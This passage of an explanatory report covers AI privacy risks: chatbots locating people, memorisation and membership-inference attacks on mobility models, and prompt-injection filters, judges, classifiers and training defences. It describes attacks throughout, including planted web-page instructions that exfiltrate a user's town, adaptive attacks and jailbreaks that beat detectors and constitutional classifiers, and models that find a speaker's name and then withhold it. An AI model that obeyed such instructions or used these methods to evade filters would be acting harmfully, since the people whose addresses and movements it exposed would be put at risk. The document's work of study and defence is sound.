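| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0.0% |

The instruction lowered accuracy more than any change to the interviews did. Automatically masking names, places and similar details reduced average accuracy only to 62.0%. Replacing true details with false ones reduced it to 34.2%, although several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors, much as some models rejected false clues in photographs.

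The instruction did not always stop models from finding a speaker's name, even when they withheld it from the final answer. The twelve configurations produced 1,716 responses, of which 989 withheld the name. In 37% of those 989, the model had already retrieved it during its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro never named anyone correctly, yet it found the speaker's name in 62% of the interviews. In one case, a model ran eight searches, two of which contained the speaker's real name, and then returned an empty list of candidates.

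In 58% of the responses that withheld the speaker's name, the model still described distinguishing details, such as the speaker's occupation and employer. One response gave a research fellow's field, two institutions and unusual type of post, which would probably let a reader find the name with an ordinary search.

An agent that refuses to give an address could already have it in its context. If the product shows the pages the agent consulted, the user may be able to find the address by opening them. A later request or an instruction planted in a web page might also extract it. AgentDoxx tested none of this. The users in its tests also didn't try to get around the privacy instruction, so the 21.6% rate is for plain requests, and a jailbreak might raise it.

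AgentDoxx turns a description into a name, and in Futurism's test Grok turned names into addresses. A stalker could combine the two abilities to get from an anonymous post to a home address, though neither test measured how often that would work.

### Whether public facts can be private

Defenders of these chatbots can reply that the addresses are already public. Dupré herself notes that the databases Grok searches generally don't violate US federal privacy law. Novak points out that in the twentieth century, every American city distributed a phone book listing most residents' numbers and addresses, and people considered this normal. He concludes that privacy is a social construct and that the change in attitudes since then isn't necessarily wrong.

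The phone book is a weaker precedent than it seems. It covered one city, so readers had to know roughly where a person lived before they could look up the address. A victim who had moved away to escape someone was therefore fairly hard to find. It also didn't list a person's employer or relatives, which Grok included without being asked.

Sherman makes a similar argument about government records. Someone who wants a paper record usually has to know the area where the person it describes lives, visit an office and perhaps wait, but can get the same record from a broker with only a name and perhaps an approximate age. Sherman concludes that copying and linking the records changes the risk even if every fact in them was already public.

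Chen and colleagues go further and treat the gathering itself as a violation of contextual integrity, because it takes information out of the setting where people shared it. For example, a university may publish a student's name to announce a scholarship, and a stranger may combine it with posts from elsewhere to build a profile. Chen and colleagues' automated agent starts with minimal details, such as a name and affiliation, and builds a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3. More than 90% of the facts in its profiles were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how often it found where a person lived.

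They divide what such an agent can learn into three levels. The first covers facts that someone has stated outright, such as a phone number. The second covers facts that a single text implies. For instance, a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne. At the third level, the agent combines several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains.

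The claim that the facts are already public fails at the third level, because nobody has published the conclusion. It is much stronger for a home address that a determined person can already buy from a broker's website. As with photographs, a refusal might stop only someone who acts on impulse or doesn't know that brokers exist. Hussain similarly distinguishes between a skilled engineer, who could manage without surveillance guidance, and a less capable person, who might not.

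The size of that effect is unknown. Hussain leaves a comparison with ordinary web search to future work, and Futurism didn't check how many of the 33 addresses its reporters could have found with a search engine in the same time. If they could have found nearly all of them, the main objections to Grok would be its convenience and the extra details it gives about relatives. That convenience would still be a serious concern because the person asking may be violent.

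A chatbot can be useful without supplying someone's home address, even if the address is public. When Novak asked Gemini for his own phone number, it refused and suggested two email addresses he had chosen to publish. An old friend could use them to contact him, and he could decide whether to reply.

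## Mobility prediction models: recovering journeys from training data

A chatbot may happen to memorise a phone number from a web page, but some models learn from people's movements by design. A mobility prediction model takes the places a person has been and predicts where they will go next. Governments use such predictions to plan public transport, and companies such as Uber use them to anticipate demand, as Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck explain in *Secrets Everywhere* (2026). If $l_1, \ldots, l_k$ are the places visited so far, the model is a function

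$$f_\theta : (l_1, \ldots, l_k) \mapsto l_{k+1}.$$

Designers of mobility prediction models have borrowed heavily from language models, treating a place as a word and a journey as a sentence. The model learns that the gym tends to follow the office, much as a language model learns that "you" tends to follow "thank". The earliest versions, called Markov models, only counted how often one place came after another. Later ones use recurrent networks, which carry information forward along a sequence, and attention, which lets the model draw on any earlier part of it. Mobility models can memorise journeys from their training data in the same way that language models can memorise sentences.

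Mobility prediction models take a list of places and times and return a score for each possible next place. They have no system prompt and follow no written instructions. Someone trying to recover a stranger's journey sends the same kind of query as a legitimate customer and has no instructions to override, so defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection don't apply.

### Four attacks on place recommendations

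In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked models that recommend the next place to visit, a feature of map services such as Google Maps. They assumed the attacker could query the model about a chosen user and see its score for every place. In one attack, they tried to find the user's most-visited place. In another, they started from one place the user had visited and tried to recover the sequence of places that followed.

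Both attacks rank candidates by the model's confidence. A model tends to give higher scores to sequences from its training data than to similar ones outside it, so the true answer ranks higher. In a small trial with ten users, 32.5% of the model's answers named the user's most-visited place, although that place accounted for only 18.7% of the users' data.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on check-ins that people in New York had posted on the social networks Foursquare and Gowalla. After filtering, the Foursquare data covered 1,070 users and 4,556 places, and the Gowalla data covered 1,419 users and 2,559 places. The most accurate model, GETNext, ranked the correct next place first in 34% of Foursquare cases and in the top ten in 71%.

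Against that model, the first attack recovered the most-visited place of about 30% of users. The paper compares its results with a random guess, which it says would succeed 0.04% of the time. That figure fits Gowalla, but for Foursquare it would be $1/4{,}556 \approx 0.02\%$. The comparison exaggerates how much the attacker learns from the model, because someone without access to the model could beat a random guess by naming the busiest places in the city.

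Recovering a whole sequence was much harder. The researchers usually tried to recover four places, and success fell as sequences grew longer because each added place was another chance for error. People who had visited few different places were the easiest targets.

#### Testing whether a record was in the training data

The other two are membership inference attacks, which test whether the training data included a particular record. One tests for a single place and the other for a whole trajectory. If the place is a clinic, a positive result can reveal as much as an address.

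The attacker needs a similar dataset to train models both with and without the record in question. These show how confident a model tends to be in each case. If $c$ is the real model's confidence, the attacker calculates

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(c \mid \text{record included})}{p(c \mid \text{record left out})}.$$

A value well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. Both tests beat guessing, and the one for single places worked better. Places that few people had visited were the most exposed, which matters because a visit to an unusual place reveals more about a person than a visit to a railway station.

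Cai and colleagues describe two realistic attackers. One is a business customer who can query the model. The other is an insider at a company that has deleted its location records, as its retention policy requires, but kept the model it trained on them.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

An attack that fails may only have been a poor attack, so researchers also measure memorisation directly. The standard measure, exposure, comes from work on language models that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2019. They planted a made-up secret, such as an ID number, in the training data. They then ranked it by the model's confidence against all the other secrets of the same format. If $R$ is the set of candidates, then

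$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank of the true item}).$$

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates. If the model ranks the true one first, exposure is $\log_2 1{,}024 - \log_2 1 = 10$ bits, the maximum. At rank 32 it is $10 - 5 = 5$ bits, and in last place it is zero. Each additional bit halves the number of candidates an attacker must try to reach the right one.

Kouam and colleagues argue that Carlini's measure can substantially understate the risk in mobility models. High confidence in a random ID number is clear evidence of memorisation, because a language model doesn't need to learn that number. But a mobility model must learn that people go home at night, and the private facts are part of that same pattern. Carlini's measure also gives one score for the whole model, based on a planted secret, while every journey in mobility data belongs to a real person and some people are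 much more exposed than others.

The choice of candidates matters too. Journeys made of random places are so implausible that a model will reject them whether or not it has memorised the real one. Kouam and colleagues therefore compare each training journey with realistic ones that the model has not seen, mostly other people's journeys with a similar pattern. The number of suitable alternatives ranged from 100 to 144,891. A journey ranked first would score 6.6 bits against the smallest set and 17.1 against the largest, so a person with few counterparts would look safer than one with many. To correct for this, they add two measures:

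$$\text{preference} = \frac{\text{rank}}{|R|}, \qquad \text{magnitude} = L(T) - \operatorname*{mean}_{T' \in R} L(T').$$

Here $L$ is the logarithm of the model's confidence in a journey, $T$ is the training journey, and $T'$ is an alternative. A preference near 0 or a clearly positive magnitude indicates memorisation.

When the researchers also tried the original method, its score did not track the exposure of real journeys. For one model, the score fell near the bottom of the range for real people, which supports their argument that it is too low. For two others, it was well above most real scores and overstated the risk, so it would be fairer to call the score unreliable than too low.

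### Who gets memorised

Kouam and colleagues tested seven models on phone records from Shanghai and Shenzhen and GPS data from a Japanese city. They trained each model on 2,000 three-day journeys. The table shows how well LSTM-simple, a simple recurrent network, memorized the places in those journeys.

| Data | Median exposure | Journeys ranked in the top 10% of their candidates | Journeys with positive magnitude |
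|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 4.19 bits | 67% | 99.4% |
| Shanghai | 1.79 bits | 21.8% | 87.1% |
| Japanese city | 5.64 bits | 88.9% | 99.95% |

If the model had learned only general habits, about 10% of journeys would be in the top 10%. All three results are above that, although Shanghai's is much closer to it. Something other than memorisation may partly explain the Japanese result. The data divides the region into 30,785 occupied grid squares, and 2,000 journeys probably miss many of them. The model would then give low scores to alternatives that pass through squares it had never seen, even if it had not memorised anyone's routine.

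People with regular lives were the most exposed. In Shenzhen, the model most strongly favoured the journeys of "routiners", who keep returning to the same few places, and was less likely to favour the journeys of people who often explored new places. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that people who visited few places were easier to trace. However, Kouam and colleagues had filled gaps in the records with each person's usual home at night and usual workplace during the day, which made everyone look more regular than they were.

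The model remembered places best. It remembered the pairing of home and work less well, and four-hour stretches of a day hardly at all.

The two studies differ on whether more accurate models leak more. Cai and colleagues found that they generally did. In Kouam and colleagues' Shenzhen test, the most accurate model, a version of DeepMove, predicted 92.7% of next places correctly and had a mean exposure of 2.49 bits. The least accurate, Graph-Flashback, predicted 32.0% and had the highest exposure, 5.07 bits. Graph-Flashback was also very small, so making a model smaller doesn't reliably protect the people in its data.

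#### From memorisation to extraction

Kouam and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day journey and wants the rest. In Shanghai, the true continuation generally ranked higher for journeys the model had memorised strongly, but this link was weaker in Shenzhen. In a second test, the attacker knew someone's home and looked for their workplace. Memorisation again helped in Shanghai but made little difference elsewhere.

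The paper's conclusion that memorised patterns are "easy to extract" goes further than these results, which show how highly the right answer ranked but not how many people's journeys an attacker would recover.

### Synthetic journeys

Some organisations want to share movement data without revealing any individual's movements. One approach is to train a generative model on real journeys and release invented ones with the same overall patterns. This looks attractive because a few place-and-time points can identify a person. Many developers have assumed that the output is private because no real person made the journeys.

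*Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, May 2026) tested that assumption by running membership inference on four generators, with full access to each model's internals. It measured the attack by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a journey from the training data higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

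The attack on MoveSim had an AUC of 0.70, a clear leak, while the attacks on LSTM-TrajGAN, DiffTraj and Diff-RNTraj scored 0.503, 0.501 and 0.495, about the 0.5 expected from chance. MoveSim was trained on GeoLife, which contains GPS traces from only 182 people, and the other three models were not, so the difference may come from the data as much as from the model's design. AUC is also an average, so an attack that does no better than chance overall can still identify a few people with confidence.

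LSTM-TrajGAN has another weakness that this test could not detect, because it takes a real journey as input each time it generates a new one. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which an overtrained version returned its input almost unchanged. Such a model can reveal the journeys it receives as input, even if they were never in its training data.

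*A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "blurring models". Researchers had considered them private because software could not match the altered journeys to the right users. Cherigui and colleagues present a new membership inference attack on these models and argue that the matching test gives a false sense of privacy.

One proposed remedy is to look for memorised journeys and blur only those. Guépin, Cisse and colleagues (2026), in *diffGHOST*, compare each synthetic journey $s$ with the closest and second-closest real ones, $T_1$ and $T_2$. They count it as memorised if

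$$\frac{d(s, T_1)}{d(s, T_2)} < k,$$

where $d$ is distance and $k$ is a chosen threshold. If a group of similar journeys contains too many memorised ones, the software adds noise to that group and leaves the others alone.

The ratio could miss the people most at risk. A commuter who takes the same route every day may contribute many nearly identical journeys. A synthetic copy would then be about equally close to two of them, so the ratio would be near 1 and the copy would pass.

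### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the randomised training process. For every set of possible outcomes $S$, the process must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less an attacker can learn about whether the record was in the training data. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. DP-SGD, the usual method, caps how far each record can shift the model at each training step, then adds random noise.

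Buchholz and colleagues describe $\varepsilon \le 1$ as strong and $\varepsilon \le 10$ as realistic. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ is very weak, because one record could make an outcome up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely. The noise may still stop known attacks in practice.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Most work on deep learning protects a single journey rather than everything one person contributes. Buchholz and colleagues' version of GeoLife has 69,504 journeys from 182 users, or about 380 each. Protecting each journey separately gives little assurance that an attacker couldn't learn the routine that hundreds of them share. Bouras and colleagues add that some published systems for movement data rest on faulty proofs, so those systems may not provide even the protection they promise.

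Cai and colleagues found that DP-SGD, despite offering only this limited protection, made place recommendations substantially less accurate. They explain that the model has to learn each user's habits from only a few records, which the noise easily obscures.

Buchholz and colleagues measured how much the added noise degraded synthetic journeys at $\varepsilon = 10$. On about 1.56 million taxi trips in Porto, the error in how the points were spread across the city roughly doubled for two models and grew eightfold for a third. The output kept the general shape of the city but lost details such as the road network. On GeoLife, a dataset less than a twentieth the size, the output was largely unusable. One type of model, a GAN, did about as well with the noise as without it, partly because it already did badly without it.

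Protecting only the most sensitive records reduces accuracy less. Cai and colleagues tried two methods that hid users' most-visited places. Both cut the first attack's success rate from 30% to 1% and reduced accuracy by 10%. The membership test for single places was harder to stop. Protecting just 30% of user-place pairs reduced accuracy by 20%. None of the defences worked well against all four attacks.

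Another approach keeps the records on users' devices. *Can We Predict Your Next Move Without Breaking Your Privacy?* (Soni, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) uses federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without uploading their raw data. The system's first guess at a user's next location was right 12.55% of the time on the Gowalla dataset. Federated learning usefully removes the central store of journeys, but the finished model could still memorise some of them and reveal them in its answers.

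### Commercial services

Nobody appears to have documented such an attack on a deployed commercial mobility model. Cai and colleagues leave tests of real services to future work, and Kouam and colleagues trained their own models on public data. Commercial models probably learn from far more than 2,000 journeys, which may reduce how much they memorise about each one.

An outsider would also have less access to the model. A map app may show a few suggestions without their scores, and it normally makes them for the logged-in account, so a stranger can't simply enter someone else's ID. Business customers and employees may have fewer restrictions, and a company that gives them detailed scores has more reason to test its model first.

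Such a test can be quick. Kouam and colleagues needed at most about 70 minutes to build a set of comparison journeys, which they could reuse for every model trained on the same data. They want privacy audits of mobility models to be mandatory.

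## Defences that inspect text: filters and detectors

Most attacks on chatbots and agents involve text that software could check. Planted instructions arrive in an invitation or a web page, and stolen data often leaves in an answer or a web address. Filters and detectors inspect this text and block whatever looks malicious. Developers like these defences because adding them doesn't require changing the model. However, Tenable got data out of Gemini even though Google already filtered images and links, and xAI's input filter missed the encrypted instructions that Grok followed.

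### What each kind of filter examines

The simplest filters are lists of keywords and patterns, such as stock phrases telling a model to ignore its instructions. One filter of this kind, tested in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged 22.9% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they resemble attacks, for example by discussing security.

A classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score text. The operator sets a threshold, and the software blocks anything that scores higher. A perplexity filter instead measures how improbable the text is as ordinary language. It can catch the random-looking strings that some automated attacks produce, but not attacks written in fluent sentences.

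Developers can also use a second language model as a judge. The judge can compare a web page with the user's request and look for instructions the user didn't give. Another design shows the judge only the request and the main model's response, so the attacker's text never reaches the judge directly.

Probes examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Output filters check answers and links before they leave the system.

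| Kind | What it examines | What it could catch if the attacker wants a town name |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | Incoming or outgoing text | A stock attack phrase, but rarely the town itself |
| Trained classifier | Pages, emails and tool results | The planted instruction, if it resembles the training examples |
| Judge model | Outside text or the planned action, alongside the user's request | An action that doesn't fit, such as opening an unknown site after a question about the calendar |
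| Probe | The model's activations | A pattern similar to those in earlier attacks of the same kind |
| Output and link filter | Answers and web addresses | The user's saved town in a web address, if the attacker hasn't disguised it |

Town names are hard to filter because they look like ordinary text. Software can recognise payment card numbers by their fixed format, but Bath and Reading are common words as well as English towns. A filter could search outgoing web addresses for the town saved in the user's account. That would have caught Tenable's sample request, which contained a city in plain text, but would also flag searches for restaurants near home.

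Even a perfect search for place names would have missed the calendar attack on Gemini, because the attack relied on the phone's IP address. Only a filter that examined the instruction, the website or the action could have stopped it.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector far more accurate than the speaker check for phone agents would produce mostly false alarms if malicious pages are rare. Suppose that one page in 100,000 contains a planted instruction. A detector catches 99% of these pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

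$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.99}{0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.98\%,$$

or about one in 100. Catching every malicious page would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the other 99,999 pages. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower.

Shire and Kim report a similar effect. The share of alarms that were real fell from 89.3% to 7.0% when there were 999 harmless inputs for every injection.

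False alarms also add up over a long task. The phone tasks that Jin and colleagues drew on took about 28 steps on average. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of screens and errors were independent, it would interrupt $1 - 0.999^{28} \approx 2.8\%$ of such tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would interrupt about a quarter of them.

### Detectors and their training data

Developers often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, checked whether those scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent. The study covered fifteen detectors and three benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo simulates an assistant for office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The table shows six of the detectors, and its last three columns give the share of injections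 each caught when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms on AgentDojo at the default setting | Caught: BIPIA | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
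| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default setting, it gave the highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change, and its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks.

PIGuard's training data explains much of this. It included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, but none of the attacks in the half that Liu used for testing. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 texts and 55.8% of those that used the other nine, so training on the wording didn't help when the text appeared inside tool results. Horizon-Labs had trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found no attack text from the three tests in the parts of its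 training data that he checked.

Shire and Kim found the same weakness in false alarms. One of their detectors almost perfectly separated attacks from harmless text in a standard test, yet wrongly flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts from public datasets. After they retrained it with 419 extra harmless examples that they had written, the false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones.

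For location data, the most worrying gap in Liu's results is in detecting planted requests for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, but the next best method caught only 39%. An instruction to mention the user's town in a reply might look just as harmless, although the study didn't test one.

General-purpose judge models caught 54% to 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks. All these rates would probably be lower in a real attack, because the benchmark attackers didn't revise their texts to get past the detector.

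### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences using adaptive attacks, which are revised to get past the defence being tested. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

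Four of the twelve defences were detectors. The others changed the prompt, trained the model to resist attacks, or ran hidden checks on it. MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, had a published attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but that rate rose to 96%. The rate against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, reached 100%.

The table gives results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo. The fixed attack used one standard text. In the adaptive attack, software revised the text up to 800 times and had access to the defended system's responses.

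| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
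| PIGuard (detector) | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

A fixed test can be misleading. The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

PIGuard was the most effective defence for Gemini, but it almost halved the number of tasks the agent completed, which fits its high false-alarm rate in Liu's study. Protect AI was just as disruptive and stopped fewer attacks. It also mistook some of the secrets the attacker was trying to steal for attacks and removed them, and its success rate excludes those cases. It would be unlikely to mistake a town name for an attack and remove it.

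These tests gave the attacker's search software unusual advantages, including the detector's score for each text, which an outsider normally wouldn't see. But the software didn't need many attempts. Among attacks on Gemini that eventually succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one.

People also beat the defences with less information. More than 500 took part in an online competition for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge without knowing which defences they might face. Many successful texts looked harmless, so a detector could catch them only by flagging ordinary text more often. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

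### Google's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind had reached similar conclusions about its own model five months earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in emails and calendar events to make Gemini send private data to an attacker. They tested the model alone, without the safeguards in Google's products.

An undefended Gemini 2.0 was easy to attack, and a highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to produce. The attacks were less successful at stealing password-reset codes, which averaged 65 characters, than passport numbers of ten characters or fewer. The team thinks this was probably because the codes were longer. If so, a town name should be at least as easy to steal as a passport number.

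The team then tried eight defences, four that changed the prompt and four that classified the text or the model's response. A perplexity filter set to allow 1% false alarms still let the best attack succeed more than 90% of the time, even though the attack had not been adapted to it. The judge models had middling results. Adapting the attacks to each defence usually made them at least as successful as before.

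The best defence was a warning, placed after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information. It held the strongest adaptive attack to 10.8% in the calendar test. But a user may want the assistant to share private information. To look up the local weather, for example, the assistant has to send the town to a weather service. The team also suspects the warning worked partly because the test was simple, with one planted text asking for one extra action.

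Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks. Attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New texts written for Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often.

| Test on Gemini 2.5 | Strongest adaptive attack | Same attack method on Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Passport number sent by email | 53.6% | 99.8% |
| Passport number written into a calendar event | 94.6% | 100% |
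| Calendar event, with the warning added | 6.2% | 10.8% |

Google's training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why training helped less with the calendar tool. Based on the last row, training and a warning seem to work better together than either does alone. The Google DeepMind team warns that its training and test attacks came from the same methods, so the results may not hold for new kinds of attack.

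### What constitutional classifiers achieve

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show that a filter with a narrow task can be hard to bypass and take little compute to run. They look for jailbreaks that extract detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution" that describes what is prohibited and what is allowed.

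The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Because it checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, attackers could get past it by disguising both so that neither looked dangerous on its own.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore judge each answer together with the prompt. Their system first applies a probe to the model's activations. As the model produces each piece of text $t$, the probe calculates

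$$p_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}_t + b),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\psi}_t$ contains the activations, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe's score is high enough, the software sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two raw scores:

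$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. It needed 3.5% as much computing power as the previous classifier system. (That figure is not a share of the cost of running Claude itself.)

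In about 1,700 hours of testing, people made roughly 198,000 attempts to break the new system. They found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. In the previous system, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but these counts alone don't prove it.

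*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one automated method evaded the deployed classifiers on three Claude models 92% to 100% of the time, with little loss in answer quality.

Protection also differs widely between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

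A similar classifier would be harder to build for location data, because the danger of giving out an address depends on who is asking, while instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. A developer could prohibit giving out private people's home addresses to anyone, but the false-refusal rate would probably be higher than 0.05%, because people ask about addresses far more often than about anything resembling a chemical weapon.

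### One attempt and many attempts

A persistent attacker can succeed against a model that usually resists, as with the secret codes in the audit of 363 models. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Similarly, in the competition in Nasr and colleagues' study, at most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any model, but participants still beat every challenge.

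Some developers publish success rates for single and repeated injection attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

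That calculation doesn't fully fit these figures. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts, but in about a fifth of the cases all 200 failed. The average probably combines situations where attacks succeed quickly with others where they almost never do, so it can't show how safe a particular task is, such as reading a calendar.

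Newer models seem to do better, at least in some settings. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 gives an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. This can't be the same test on which Opus 4.6 got a perfect score, because the newer Opus 4.8 would then appear much worse than Opus 4.6.

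Anthropic's summary from June 2026 is more cautious about progress. It describes Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, though Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside injection test by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these results measures the theft of location data, and a rate measured on coding tasks may not apply to an assistant that reads invitations or controls a phone.

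The relevant number of attempts depends on the attack. Someone who sends a victim 100 strange invitations will probably attract attention. But the owner of a popular website can try once on each visitor, and if 100,000 visitors use a vulnerable assistant, a 1% success rate would produce about 1,000 victims. An attacker can also test attacks on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked.

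An attacker who practises a jailbreak sends many similar queries, so a company could look for groups of them instead of judging each one separately. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) concludes that this isn't enough. Such a system can detect the attack only if it still has all the attacker's earlier queries when it checks the latest one. The study assumes that the defender can't see which account sent each query. A company that can may do better, unless the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts.

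## Defences that separate instructions from data and limit what can be sent

A filter can only stop attacks it detects. Other defences try to make planted text harmless even when it goes undetected. Some train the model to treat outside text only as information, and others surround the model with software that stops that text from triggering actions.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a nearby pharmacy and summarise a web page about hay fever. The page's owner has planted instructions for the assistant to put the user's location into a web address and open that address, similar to the attacks on the browsing tools of Gemini and Grok.

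### Training the model to separate them

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which gives some parts of the input more authority than others. The rankings that AI vendors now publish follow the same idea. A model trained this way should ignore the planted instructions on the hay fever page, because the hierarchy gives web pages no authority.

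Other researchers tried to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer to the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved markers and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that follows instructions planted in the data.

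These methods work much better against familiar attacks than against adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues almost always succeeded against spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and against a model trained with a version of SecAlign.

Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that current models resist planted instructions mostly because the wording resembles attacks seen in training. To be protected against new wording, a model would have to register that the text came from a web page. Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, their classifier still scored this text as 76% to 88% user text and never more than 20% tool output.

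An attacker may not need to imitate a user's style if the planted text claims to come from the user. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates for planting the same command. Those that simply stated that the text came from the user made up 24% of the templates but all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the model treated the command as the user's.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trace the problem to the model's architecture. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same in an instruction as in data. ASIDE changes the embedding $\mathbf e$ to

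$$\mathbf e' = \begin{cases}\mathbf e & \text{in an instruction}\\ R\mathbf e & \text{in data,}\end{cases}$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The rotation preserves the relations between words in the data, but the model can now tell data from instructions at its first layer.

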